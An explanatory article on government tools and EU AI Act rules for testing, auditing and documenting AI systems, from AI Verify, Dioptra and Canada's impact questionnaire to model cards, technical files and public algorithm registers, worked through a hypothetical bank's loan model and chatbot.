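# Government tools for describing, testing and auditing AI models

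## What the tools are, who makes them and what the law requires

Since the early 2020s, public bodies in several countries have published tools that help an organisation show how its AI behaves and how well it manages that AI. Some are software for testing a model, and others are checklists for managers or standard forms for recording what a model is for and how accurate it is. Government agencies build them, often with universities and the companies that will later use them. Most are free, and nobody has to use them. In the European Union, however, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is making some testing and description a legal duty, though it leaves the method of testing largely open.

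A hypothetical bank uses one AI model to score loan applications and an AI chatbot to answer customers' questions. Like many real banks, it wants to know that both work properly, and it may one day have to prove that they do.

### Models, systems and the qualities under test

An AI model is the trained component, in this case the program that turns an applicant's details into a score. An AI system is the model plus the software, data and people around it. Here these include the application form, the database of past repayments, the cut-off score for lending and the clerk who handles appeals. A fault can occur in any part of the system. If a software update starts to send yearly income where the model expects monthly income, the bank will lend to people it should refuse, and testing the model alone will not reveal the error. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements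 for AI Robustness Auditing*, reviewed 74 studies and put the results to 128 practitioners. They list failures between components as one difficulty, because such failures make it hard to say when testing the model is enough.

The distinction between models and systems also matters in law. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the AI Act regulates systems, and that the only models it regulates are general-purpose ones such as large language models. Technical research mostly concerns models, so a published method for making a classifier more robust may address only part of what a bank has to show under the Act.

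Robustness means keeping to stated acceptable behaviour when inputs or operating conditions change, and it always refers to a particular change. A loan model that tolerates rounding errors in people's incomes may still fail in a recession, when the applicants are different. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that evidence about one kind of change does not apply to every other kind. Reliability means performing the required function consistently under stated conditions over a stated time. A bank's chatbot is reliable if it gives the right overdraft fee every day for a year under normal traffic. Whether it also does so when a customer misspells half the question is a matter of robustness.

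Responsibility, the least precise of the three words, covers the qualities other than performance that these tools assess, chiefly fairness, explainability, privacy and accountability. For example, a loan system can be accurate, robust and reliable and still refuse women more often than men with the same finances.

Testing, auditing and certification are different activities, though people also use the words interchangeably. A test is a measurement. For example, a bank might take 1,000 old loan applications, change each stated income by 2%, run them through its loan system again and find that 30 decisions change. An audit is a structured judgement of whether the evidence supports a claim, within a stated scope and against stated criteria. An auditor would want to know whether 30 in 1,000 is within the limit the bank set beforehand, whether the old applications resemble today's, and whether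 the bank tested the version it uses. Certification is a formal statement, usually by an outside body, that a product or organisation meets a published standard or legal requirement. A certificate is only as reliable as the tests and audits behind it, and even a reliable one is of little use to a buyer if the standard doesn't cover what the buyer cares about.

### Descriptions, technical tests and process checks

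A description records facts about a system for others to read. For example, the AI Act's article on accuracy and robustness, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires the instructions for use of a high-risk system to declare its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. For the loan system, the instructions might state that the model correctly predicted repayment for 91% of last year's borrowers. An inspector can quickly check whether that statement is there, but needs a test to find out whether it is true.

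A technical test measures how a model or system behaves on chosen inputs. Dioptra is a US government platform for running such tests. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a modular design that lets researchers swap datasets, models, attacks and defences to compare how well each defence works.

A process check uses documents and interviews to establish that an organisation did what it should have done. Singapore's AI Verify consists largely of such checks. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* sets out each one as a principle, an outcome, a process and evidence. For transparency, for instance, the outcome is that the people affected can find out, in accessible form, the system's purpose, limits and risks. The process is to design an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy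 document. A bank that has the document passes, but the check does not test whether any customer understood what the bank's chatbot was.

The framework divides its 106 checks very unevenly among 11 principles. Safety has 17, transparency 15, security and accountability 14 each, robustness 10, fairness 6 and explainability 1. A company could pass 105 of the 106 checks and still fail the only one on explainability, so a total score means little without the breakdown by principle.

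In practice, some tools are of more than one kind. AI Verify also comes with software that runs technical tests and produces a report that a company can show to others. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* states that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a tested system is free from risk or bias.

### The makers

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's government agency for the digital economy and media, started AI Verify. IMDA later set up the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit, to develop the tools further with outside programmers and companies.

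The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US federal agency for measurement science. Its cybersecurity centre built Dioptra. NIST also publishes a general, voluntary framework to help organisations manage AI risks.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that evaluates advanced models. It publishes Inspect, open-source software for testing language models and the applications built on them.

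The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes few such tools. It enforces parts of the AI Act through its AI Office, issues guidelines, and commissions the technical standards that will specify what the Act requires.

PEReN, the French state's centre of expertise for digital regulation, is a team of data scientists and developers that other public bodies can call on. According to its *Rapport d'activité 2023*, it answers jointly to the ministers for the economy, communication and digital affairs, and it serves ministries and independent regulators. It has no regulatory powers, and in 2023 it had no budget line of its own, a weak position for a service that several regulators had come to depend on.

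### How a tool gets made

Singapore started with written advice, issuing a Model AI Governance Framework for private companies in January 2019 and later a self-assessment guide to accompany it. These described good practice but gave companies no way to measure it. On 25 May 2022, IMDA and Singapore's data protection commission launched AI Verify for an international pilot. The AI Verify Foundation calls this release a minimum viable product, meaning a first version good enough to try out. IMDA and the commission had consulted companies of different sizes and sectors, including Google, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines and two banks, DBS and Standard Chartered. More than 50 companies took an interest in the pilot.

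On 7 June 2023 the makers released the framework and the software as open source, so anyone could read the code, run it and propose changes. The reason IMDA gives for the release, and for the Foundation that went with it, is that methods for testing AI were still young and no single agency had all the expertise. The early software only handled models that sort cases into classes or predict a number, from tables or images. Our invented bank could have used it to test its loan model but not its chatbot. The update of 29 May 2025 extended the testing framework to generative AI, which produces text or images.

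This way of working has the advantage that companies that have to use a tool know which questions they can answer and which documents they keep. The drawback is that some of the firms that helped shape the tests sell the systems that the tests are for. Google and Microsoft took part in the original consultation, and IMDA later listed both among the Foundation's premier members, who set its strategic direction. Open code offsets this somewhat because outsiders can see what the tests measure, but it doesn't make up for tests that were never written.

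In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI systems by benchmarking (running a fixed set of questions and scoring the answers) and red teaming (searching deliberately for inputs that make a system fail). IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) lists Singapore's AI Verify toolkit and a separate starter kit for testing language-model applications among the standard's foundations. The standard is meant to make results reproducible and comparable. At present two laboratories can test the same chatbot with different questions and scoring methods, and report figures that can't be compared. The proposal went to a meeting of more than 35 national standards bodies, any of which may want changes, so a company that builds its testing around the April version may have to revise it.

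NIST, by contrast, built Dioptra to solve a measurement problem. Researchers kept publishing attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them, and judging a defence requires testing it under many different conditions. Dioptra is a testbed with interchangeable parts, which makes this possible. It is meant for researchers who know how to set up an experiment. It contains neither a list of duties nor a report that a compliance officer at the bank could give to the board.

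Some work in France is at an earlier stage and has no method yet. In 2022 PEReN and Inria, the French national research institute for computer science, advertised a joint doctorate on auditing models that change. The proposal, *Auditing the mutations of online AI-models* by Verney, Le Merrer and Trédan, starts from the fact that an audit happens at one moment while the model keeps changing, through retraining or ordinary code updates. A supervisor who examines the bank's loan model in March may know little about the version running in June.

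An auditor could already use existing techniques to check whether a classifier had changed. The proposal is to measure how much it has changed, as a distance, when the auditor can only send queries and read the answers. A crude method would be to send the same 500 applications in March and in June and count the decisions that differ; if 20 do, the distance is 4%. But 500 queries may be more than a company will tolerate, and the 20 changes might make the model fairer or less fair. Verney and colleagues therefore want a measure that needs few queries and, if possible, shows whether the model has moved towards or away from compliance with the law. The plan was to alter a large public model by further training and compare candidate measures by their precision for a given number of queries. The student was then to design a platform that spoils the measurement, with the aim of proving what an auditor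 can never find out from queries alone.

A doctorate of this kind may produce no software. A proof that some audit is impossible would still be useful to a regulator, who could then stop relying on that audit and ask for more access. In France, research reaches supervisors fairly directly. The ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers, is building its own method for auditing AI. *Encadrement et surveillance de l'IA dans le secteur financier* (2026), which the ACPR presented to the industry on 1 July 2026, lists PEReN and Inria among the outside bodies the ACPR draws on.

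### What is voluntary and what is law

AI Verify, Dioptra, Inspect and NIST's risk framework are voluntary. So are international standards such as the proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, unless a law or contract requires them. No authority will fine a bank for declining to use voluntary tools or standards, but the bank may find them hard to avoid if its customers or insurers begin to ask for the reports.

The AI Act is binding, and its duties depend on what a system is for. It bans a few uses. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which are either used for sensitive purposes such as education, employment and credit (Annex III) or form part of products already under safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I). For most other systems, the only duties are to inform people.

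The loan system belongs to the first group. According to the ACPR presentation, which summarises draft guidelines from the Commission, every AI system that assesses a person's creditworthiness for access to essential services is high-risk, even if a human is involved in the process. Systems that only set the interest rate, or whose main purpose is to detect fraud, fall outside this category. Many banks score loans with logistic regression, a statistical formula much older than modern machine learning, and the ACPR reports that it is still uncertain whether this counts as AI under the Act. European financial authorities tried to have the question settled in this year's amendments but failed.

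Those amendments also postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, delayed them because, according to its preamble, the technical standards, national authorities and assessment bodies were late. Under the amended Article 113, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles written before July, and some written since, give the old dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* includes the changes, and its main steps affect the bank as follows.

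| Date | What starts to apply | Effect on the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first bans | It must avoid the banned uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models | These fall on the firm that supplies the chatbot's model |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement, including for general-purpose models | The chatbot must tell customers that it is an AI |
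| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes without consent and for child abuse material; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content | An older chatbot may need machine-readable marks on its output |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems | The loan system, if it is new or substantially redesigned |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | None |

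Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already in service before the duties begin in December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are the exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. If the bank launches its loan system in November 2027 and then makes no significant change to its design, the high-risk duties do not apply to it. This gives companies a reason to launch early and put off redesigns, including ones that would improve the system. General banking law still applies. The ACPR says it already has the power to examine banks' AI under existing rules, but admits that it does not yet use that power.

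Certification plays a limited part. A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act before it goes on sale, and only bodies designated by a member state may carry out outside assessments. The Omnibus lists the types of system for which a body can seek designation, and the only Annex III uses on the list are biometric systems. The provider of a loan system makes the assessment itself.

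### The Commission's powers and the fines

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It may demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require measures to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. The Commission says it prefers to hold technical talks with the companies first and use its formal powers only if those talks fall short.

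The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code as well as ordinary access. It can also appoint outside experts to run an evaluation, after checking their ties with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. On paper, these inspection powers are much stronger than those any voluntary tool relies on. They apply to the supplier of the model underneath the bank's chatbot and affect the bank only indirectly.

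Under the European Commission's *Article 101* text, a provider of a general-purpose model that breaks the rules or refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Owotogbe and colleagues cite the same ceiling, from Article 99, for companies that breach the duties on high-risk systems. A bank with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €30 million. For "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business, the amended Act sets the ceiling at the lower of the two figures. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million risks a fine of at most €3 million, while a larger organisation with the same turnover risks up to €15 million.

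### What Article 15 asks for

Article 15 is the part of the Act most relevant to robustness testing. It requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both within it and in its environment. If it keeps learning after launch, its developer must guard against feedback loops, in which the system's output distorts the data it later learns from. For example, a loan model that retrains only on the people it approved has no data on which of the people it refused would have repaid. The system must also withstand attacks, such as tampering with the training data or inputs designed to cause a mistake.

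Nolte and colleagues find that the AI Act does not define robustness, which is a new term in EU legislation. Nor does it define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance. Researchers count resistance to deliberate attack as one form of robustness, but Article 15 puts deliberate attacks under cybersecurity and accidents under robustness. The EU's older Cybersecurity Act puts both under cybersecurity. This matters in practice because a certificate under the older law can count as proof of compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, and it is unclear how much of what the AI Act calls robustness such a certificate covers.

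The larger gap is that Article 15 contains no figures. EU product laws usually set the aim and leave the measurements to technical standards. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act by 30 April 2025. Once the Commission accepts them, a company that follows them will be presumed to comply, which is a strong reason to use them even though they are formally voluntary. Following an ISO/IEC standard such as Singapore's does not by itself create this presumption. In July 2026 the ACPR was still waiting for the European standards. Until they arrive, a bank that wants to call its loan system robust has to choose its own conditions, measure and limit.

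## Turning a requirement into a claim that can be tested

Article 15 sets a standard of "appropriate" robustness, which is too vague to test a loan system against directly. A tester needs a narrower statement, called a robustness claim. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, the claim names the object being tested, which may be a model, a component or a whole system. It also states the acceptable behaviour, the conditions under which the object must maintain it, and the acceptance criterion, which is the result that counts as good enough. Their example is an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when its pictures contain random noise of a stated strength.

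### The bank's two claims

The invented bank's loan model predicts who will repay. The bank runs it on 1,000 past applications with known outcomes, and the model is right on 880 of them, or 88%. Applicants often round or misremember their income, so the bank also wants to know how errors in that field affect the model's predictions. The bank's chatbot, which uses a language model licensed from a supplier, answers customers' questions about fees. The bank writes one claim for each.

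| Part of the claim | Loan model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The version of the model now in use | The licensed model plus the bank's instructions and fee documents |
| Acceptable behaviour | Predicts repayment correctly | Gives correct fee information |
| Conditions | Random errors of up to 10% in the income field | Fee questions as customers really write them |
| Acceptance criterion | At least 83% right | At most 5% of answers wrong |

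"Random errors of up to 10%" still needs a definition. Here the tester changes every income separately, and any change between minus 10% and plus 10% is equally likely. An applicant who earns €30,000 might appear with €27,400 or €32,100. A tester who altered only one application in ten could describe the test in the same words, but the model would pass it much more easily.

Accuracy may also be too crude a measure. The criterion allows the number of correct answers to fall from 880 to 830. Suppose the income errors turn 85 right answers into wrong ones and 35 wrong answers into right ones. The model then passes with exactly 83% accuracy, even though a small error in one field changed the results for 120 of the 1,000 applicants. A bank that cares about consistent treatment should also limit how many results may change.

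Somebody also has to choose the 83% threshold, and the AI Verify Foundation leaves such choices to the company. One of its checks is whether repeated runs on the same input stay within the "accepted limits of the AI system owner", and another is whether the owner has picked any metrics at all. An owner can therefore pass by setting lenient limits. This is harder to do if the bank fixes the threshold before the test and gives a reason for it, for example that its previous scoring method was right 83% of the time. A bank that has already seen a result of 81% will be tempted to justify a threshold of 80%. Even a result of 84% may not show that the model meets the 83% threshold, since a sample of 1,000 leaves a margin of error.

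The chatbot could satisfy the claim by responding to every fee question with the bank's phone number, since it would never give wrong information. The bank therefore needs a second criterion for how many questions the chatbot must actually answer. The mix of questions also matters, because the price of a replacement card is easier to get right than the overdraft fee on a joint account. Even a 5% error rate would allow 500 wrong answers a month if customers ask 10,000 fee questions.

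### Why one kind of change is no guide to another

Consider a much simpler loan model that approves everyone with a stated income of at least €30,000. Random errors of up to 10% can change the decision only for people who really earn between about €27,300 and €33,300. Some of them are wrongly approved and others wrongly rejected, so the number of approvals changes little. But if applicants learn the threshold and overstate their income by 10%, everyone who earns more than about €27,300 gets a loan. The errors are in the same field and no larger than before, but now they all raise the stated income.

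In a recession, the stated incomes may still be accurate, but people on €35,000 lose their jobs more often, so the same income predicts repayment less well. Adding noise to the income field would not have shown this in advance. A very good result in the noise test can also be misleading, because it may only mean that the model hardly uses income. Such a model might depend heavily on past repayment records and fail when those are missing.

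For this reason, Owotogbe and colleagues want an audit to state which conditions it leaves out and why, and whether it covers deliberate attacks, accidental changes or both. The bank's claim covers only random mistakes in one field, so deliberate overstatement, missing records and a recession each need their own claim and test.

### What else an audit has to cover

A clear claim is only one of the 43 requirements for robustness audits that Owotogbe and colleagues derived from 74 records. Their searches returned 2,890 records, of which they read 606 in full before selecting the 74. Other requirements say that an auditor should check the test data for errors, disclose who pays for the audit, and find out whether a change that improves robustness makes fairness or accuracy worse.

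In July and August 2026 the researchers asked 1,720 people, found through GitHub and LinkedIn, to rate each requirement. They received 128 usable replies, and 81.2% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". The least popular requirement, to involve people in the audit according to how much a failure would affect them, had 72% agreement. Two respondents pointed out that the list neglected outside suppliers, so the researchers added a 44th requirement to cover them. This requirement matters a great deal for the bank's chatbot, because the supplier can change the language model without the bank's involvement and the bank may be unable to inspect it. In that case, the auditor should state how far this limits the conclusion.

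This level of agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Few people would deny that an auditor should check the data, and the researchers note that respondents tend to rate such worthy-sounding items favourably. About 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and only a third had taken part in robustness audits or assessments. Deloitte, which sells audits, paid for part of the research, though the researchers report that it had no influence on the design or the analysis. Above all, nobody has yet tried the 44 requirements in a real audit or checked whether two auditors using them would reach the same conclusion about the same system. For now, the list is most useful for finding gaps in an audit plan.

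### Canada's score for depth of scrutiny

One respondent warned against "over-burdening low risk systems". Canada's federal government addresses this problem by scoring systems with a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which a department must complete before it automates a decision. This requirement applies even if an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

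The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about what the department has done to reduce that risk, worth up to 77. Questions about data can add up to 55 risk points and questions about the impact on people up to 52, but questions about the algorithm can add only 15. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the project at one of four levels. Level I goes up to 25%, level II to 50%, level III to 75% and level IV to 100%.

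If a department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, its project's risk score falls by 15%. A project with 48 risk points, or 28% of the maximum, is at level II. If the department earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, the score falls to 40.8, or 24%, and the project drops to level I, but with 61 points it stays at level II.

That single point decides whether an outside expert must review the project, because review starts at level II under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Levels II and III need at least one expert, and level IV needs several, who write at least two independent reports. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before it starts using the system.

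The reviewers begin by checking the department's answers, since everything else depends on the score. Level I systems have no reviewers, so if a wrongly low score puts a system at level I, the people most likely to notice the error never see it. The instructions make this error more likely by requiring a department that doesn't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for questions about precautions, but for questions about risk it makes a system appear safer the less the department knows about it. One completed form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage a workload of claims, shows a score of 30 and level I, with no peer review required.

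*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studies the form for a system that sorts visitor-visa applications. The system can find an applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse a visa. The form puts the system at level II and rates its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written explanation, so a reader learns little about how the department reached that rating.

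Das and colleagues compared the form with Reddit posts by applicants, who wrote about urgent job offers and about needing their parents with them before a birth. They argue that the form misses the harm done by waiting and uncertainty. The posts can't show that the sorting system delayed anyone, and people who post on Reddit are not typical of all applicants. But the posts suggest that the form should include a question about what happens to the people whom the system doesn't move forward quickly.

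The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* site offers the questionnaire under an open licence, so the bank could use it too, but nobody would check the bank's answers. The EU's list of high-risk purposes is cruder than a score, but a company can't lower its risk level by answering "unknown". Neither method helps the bank decide whether 83% is good enough.

### Choosing a tool

Owotogbe and colleagues advise auditors to start from the claim and then look for a test, rather than run whatever software is at hand and report what it measures.

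The choice of test depends first on the kind of system. A short program can compare the loan model's predictions with what borrowers did, but a person or another model has to read and judge the chatbot's answers. The AI Verify Foundation marks each of its checks as suitable for traditional AI, generative AI or both. For example, it marks measuring how much each input contributed to a result as suitable only for traditional AI.

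The stage of the project matters because a questionnaire is most useful while the design can still change, and a test needs a working system. The last consideration is who will read the result. An engineer needs the settings and the individual failures, while a board member needs a conclusion and its limits. The table applies these considerations to the bank and includes Fairlearn, an open-source library for comparing a model's results across groups of people.

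| Task | System | Stage | Tool | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide how much scrutiny is due | Either | Design, then again before launch | Canada's questionnaire | Managers |
| Measure accuracy with altered incomes | Loan model | Before launch | A short program of the bank's own, or Dioptra | Engineers |
| Score answers about fees | Chatbot | Before launch and after supplier updates | Inspect | Developers |
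| Compare results for men and women | Loan model | Before launch and in use | Fairlearn | Data scientists |
| Check policies and records | Either | Before launch and in use | AI Verify's process checks | Compliance staff, outside auditors |

The bank should record the version and main settings of whichever tool it uses. If the software adds errors of up to 5% by default and nobody changes the setting, the bank will have tested a different and easier claim than the one it meant to test.

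### Where tools are missing

Many tools help with setting standards and measuring models, but few help with the rest of an audit. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 390 tools and draws on interviews with 35 people who carry out AI audits or build tools for them. Of the 390 tools, 184 were for choosing and managing standards, but only 8% of these contained any code or data, and 75 were statements of principle and similar documents. Another 116 measured performance. Only 43 helped auditors discover harms, 13 helped people press for change afterwards, and 2 helped communicate the results.

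The shortage of tools for discovering harms makes it harder to know which claims to write. The bank can't write a claim about applicants misstating their income until somebody notices the problem, and the people who notice may be customers or branch staff who never see the model. Auditors in the interviews knew they should involve those affected but often lacked the means. One, uneasy about how readily lawmakers were writing audits into policy, asked, "What are we auditing for?" Ojewale and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 152 practitioners, in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit.

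These counts need some caution because the search ended in September 2023 and mostly found English-language tools from Western organisations. A low count also isn't always a gap, because an auditor can communicate results in an ordinary written report. A later workshop paper, *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, extends the survey to more than 400 tools and finds the same shortages. It also finds that tools for evaluating models often work in a single language and don't account for the setting in which people use the model. If the bank tests its chatbot only in English, meeting the 5% limit is very little evidence of how the chatbot will perform for a customer who writes in Polish.

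There is also little evidence that existing tools improve anything. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) analysed 37 publications on how to evaluate such tools. Most of the evaluations covered whether a tool was easy to use and largely left out whether it changed how developers build AI.

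## Describing a model: model cards, technical files and public registers

The bank now needs to record its claims about its loan model and its chatbot, along with what each system is for, what data went into it and where it is likely to fail. Several standard documents exist for this. A model card is usually public, an EU technical file is for the authorities, and a government register is for citizens and journalists as well as experts.

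### Model cards and datasheets

Researchers invented the two oldest of these documents. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet for datasets, named after the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. It records who collected the data and why, how they cleaned and labelled it, and what it is suitable for. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short standard document that describes a model's purpose, data, test results and limits. They wanted it to show results for different groups of people side by side, since a good average can hide a poor result for a minority.

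Datasheets and model cards are separate because one dataset can be used to build many models. If a bank's repayment records leave out customers who had a payment holiday, that omission belongs in the datasheet, where the builders of the next model will also look.

According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), model cards are the main form of documentation on Hugging Face, the best-known public site for sharing models. Government tools use them too. The AI Verify Foundation accepts a model card as evidence for one of the transparency checks in its testing framework. Where applicable, the card should cover accuracy, confidence scores, intended uses, limitations, a risk assessment, red teaming results and the history of the training data. Like the framework's other process checks, this one requires the document but not proof that its figures are right.

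### A card for the loan model

The bank's card could be as short as this.

| Entry | Loan model |
|---|---|
| Version | 3.2, tested on 1 October 2026 |
| Purpose | Predicts whether an applicant will repay a personal loan |
| Unsuitable for | Mortgages and business loans |
| Training data | 40,000 personal loans granted from 2019 to 2023 |
| Test data | 1,000 other loans from the same years, kept out of training |
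| Accuracy | 880 of 1,000 right (88%) |
| Accuracy by group | Employees: 712 of 800 (89%). Self-employed: 168 of 200 (84%) |
| Conditions not tested | Errors in stated income (test planned), missing repayment records, a recession, differences between men and women, applicants the bank refused |

An auditor who has version 3.2 and the same 1,000 loans can repeat the test and should get 880 right answers. If the last four rows were replaced with "performs well on diverse data", nobody could prove the claim wrong, because it doesn't name the data or explain what "well" means.

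The group figures also help readers whose circumstances differ from the average. For example, if half of a branch's applicants are self-employed, the bank should expect about 86.5% accuracy there rather than 88%, other things being equal.

A company has little incentive to fill in the last row, although it may be the most useful to an outsider. For example, the 88% does not cover the applicants the bank refused, some of whom would have repaid.

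### The EU technical file

A card of this length is not enough for a high-risk system in the EU. The law, as amended in July 2026 and reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 11* page, requires the provider to write a technical file before the system goes on sale or into use, and to keep it up to date. The provider is the company that develops the system or has it developed under its own name. The bank built its own loan system, so it would have to write the file once the high-risk duties apply to it. The file is for national authorities and any outside body that assesses the system, and Article 11 gives customers no right to see it.

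The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents of a technical file. The file starts with a general description of the system, including its purpose, its version and how it connects to other software. It then describes how the provider built the system, including the main design choices, the assumptions about the people it will affect, and any components from other companies. The provider must describe the training data in datasheets that cover where the data came from and how they were selected, labelled and cleaned. The file must also cover human oversight, cybersecurity, risk management, changes made over the system's life and the plan for monitoring it in use.

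The requirements on testing go well beyond an ordinary model card. The provider must include test logs and reports, dated and signed by the person responsible, so an inspector can compare them with the summary figures and knows whom to question. The file must give the system's accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends it to be used. It must also explain why the chosen measures suit the system. This could be awkward for the bank, because plain accuracy counts a bad loan and a rejected good customer as equal mistakes, though they cost the bank and the customer very different amounts.

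Hub France IA, a French AI industry association, points out in its guide to the Act that until the European technical standards are published, it is unclear how much detail on robustness the technical file needs. A provider without such standards to follow must describe its own solutions in detail.

People who use a high-risk system receive a shorter document, the instructions for use. According to Hub France IA, the instructions cover the system's declared accuracy, the circumstances that may change that accuracy, and known misuses that could be dangerous. At the bank, the staff who work with the loan scores would read them.

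### Documentation for general-purpose models

The bank's chatbot runs on another company's language model, and that company has its own documentation duties. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires providers of general-purpose models to document details including the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), training data, computing power and energy use. Only providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also describe in detail their evaluations, the results and any adversarial testing. Most free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from these duties.

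The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns the list into a Model Documentation Form. Each entry has boxes showing whether it may go to the Commission's AI Office, national authorities, or "downstream providers" that build systems on the model, such as the bank.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | The bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
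| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Broad types and sources of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steps to detect bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The supplier should offer the bank its part of the form without being asked. The authorities receive their part only if the AI Office requests it, and each request must give a legal basis and a purpose. The public receives nothing automatically, though the code encourages companies to consider publishing some of the documentation. Suppliers must keep old versions of the documentation for 10 years after the model's release, which would help an investigator reconstruct what a supplier knew at the time.

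Some parts of the form require little detail, with a recommended length of 20 words for the architecture and 200 for the intended uses. More importantly, the form has no field for test results, although Article 53 of the Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, requires the documentation to include "the results of its evaluation". According to the code, following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

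The bank would therefore not learn from a completed form how often the model gets facts wrong. It can ask for any further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the supplier should normally answer within 14 days, though it can protect its trade secrets. A sensible request would be for the model's results on banking questions in the languages the bank's customers use.

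The code is voluntary, but the legal duties apply to companies whether or not they sign it. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency duties. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

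### Public registers

Some governments also publish records of the algorithms they use. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies fill in and publish on the government's website. The UK government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021) describes two tiers. The first gives basic information for people with no technical knowledge, and the second adds detail for civil society groups, academics and the media.

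The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Developing the Algorithmic Transparency Standard in the open* (2022) explains that, after trials, the UK government added fields to the standard for model performance and for the cleaning, completeness and representativeness of the data. In 2024 the unit regrouped the technical fields to match the practice of model and dataset cards. On 6 February 2024 the government made the standard mandatory for all its departments. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages the rest of the public sector to use it.

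The number of records grew from just over 70 in May 2025 to 125 by April 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* and *Designing transparency for government AI*. It is hard to tell whether 125 is a lot without knowing how many tools are in use. The Government Digital Service reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the tools within the standard's scope that they had identified by March 2025. This excludes tools that departments found or bought later, as well as arm's-length bodies, the agencies that work at some distance from ministers. The service's description of the result as a "full picture" of central government services is therefore too generous.

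Outside critics see larger gaps in the UK register. *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*, by ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decisions, reports that many high-risk systems known to UK civil society groups are still missing from it. ADM+S gives no count, and some of the missing systems may belong to bodies that don't have to file records. In that case, the government could meet its target and still leave out systems that matter a great deal to the public.

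France has had a law on the transparency of public algorithms since 2016, but the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 5* (2026), the record of a parliamentary hearing on 17 March 2026, mentions no official inventory on the British scale. Public bodies that ignore the law face no penalty. Soizic Pénicaud, co-founder of the Observatoire des algorithmes publics, testified under oath that the group's 70 volunteers had listed 120 systems and, as far as Pénicaud could recall, had found budget information for only 14 of them. The Dutch government's register, by comparison, had 1,384 systems.

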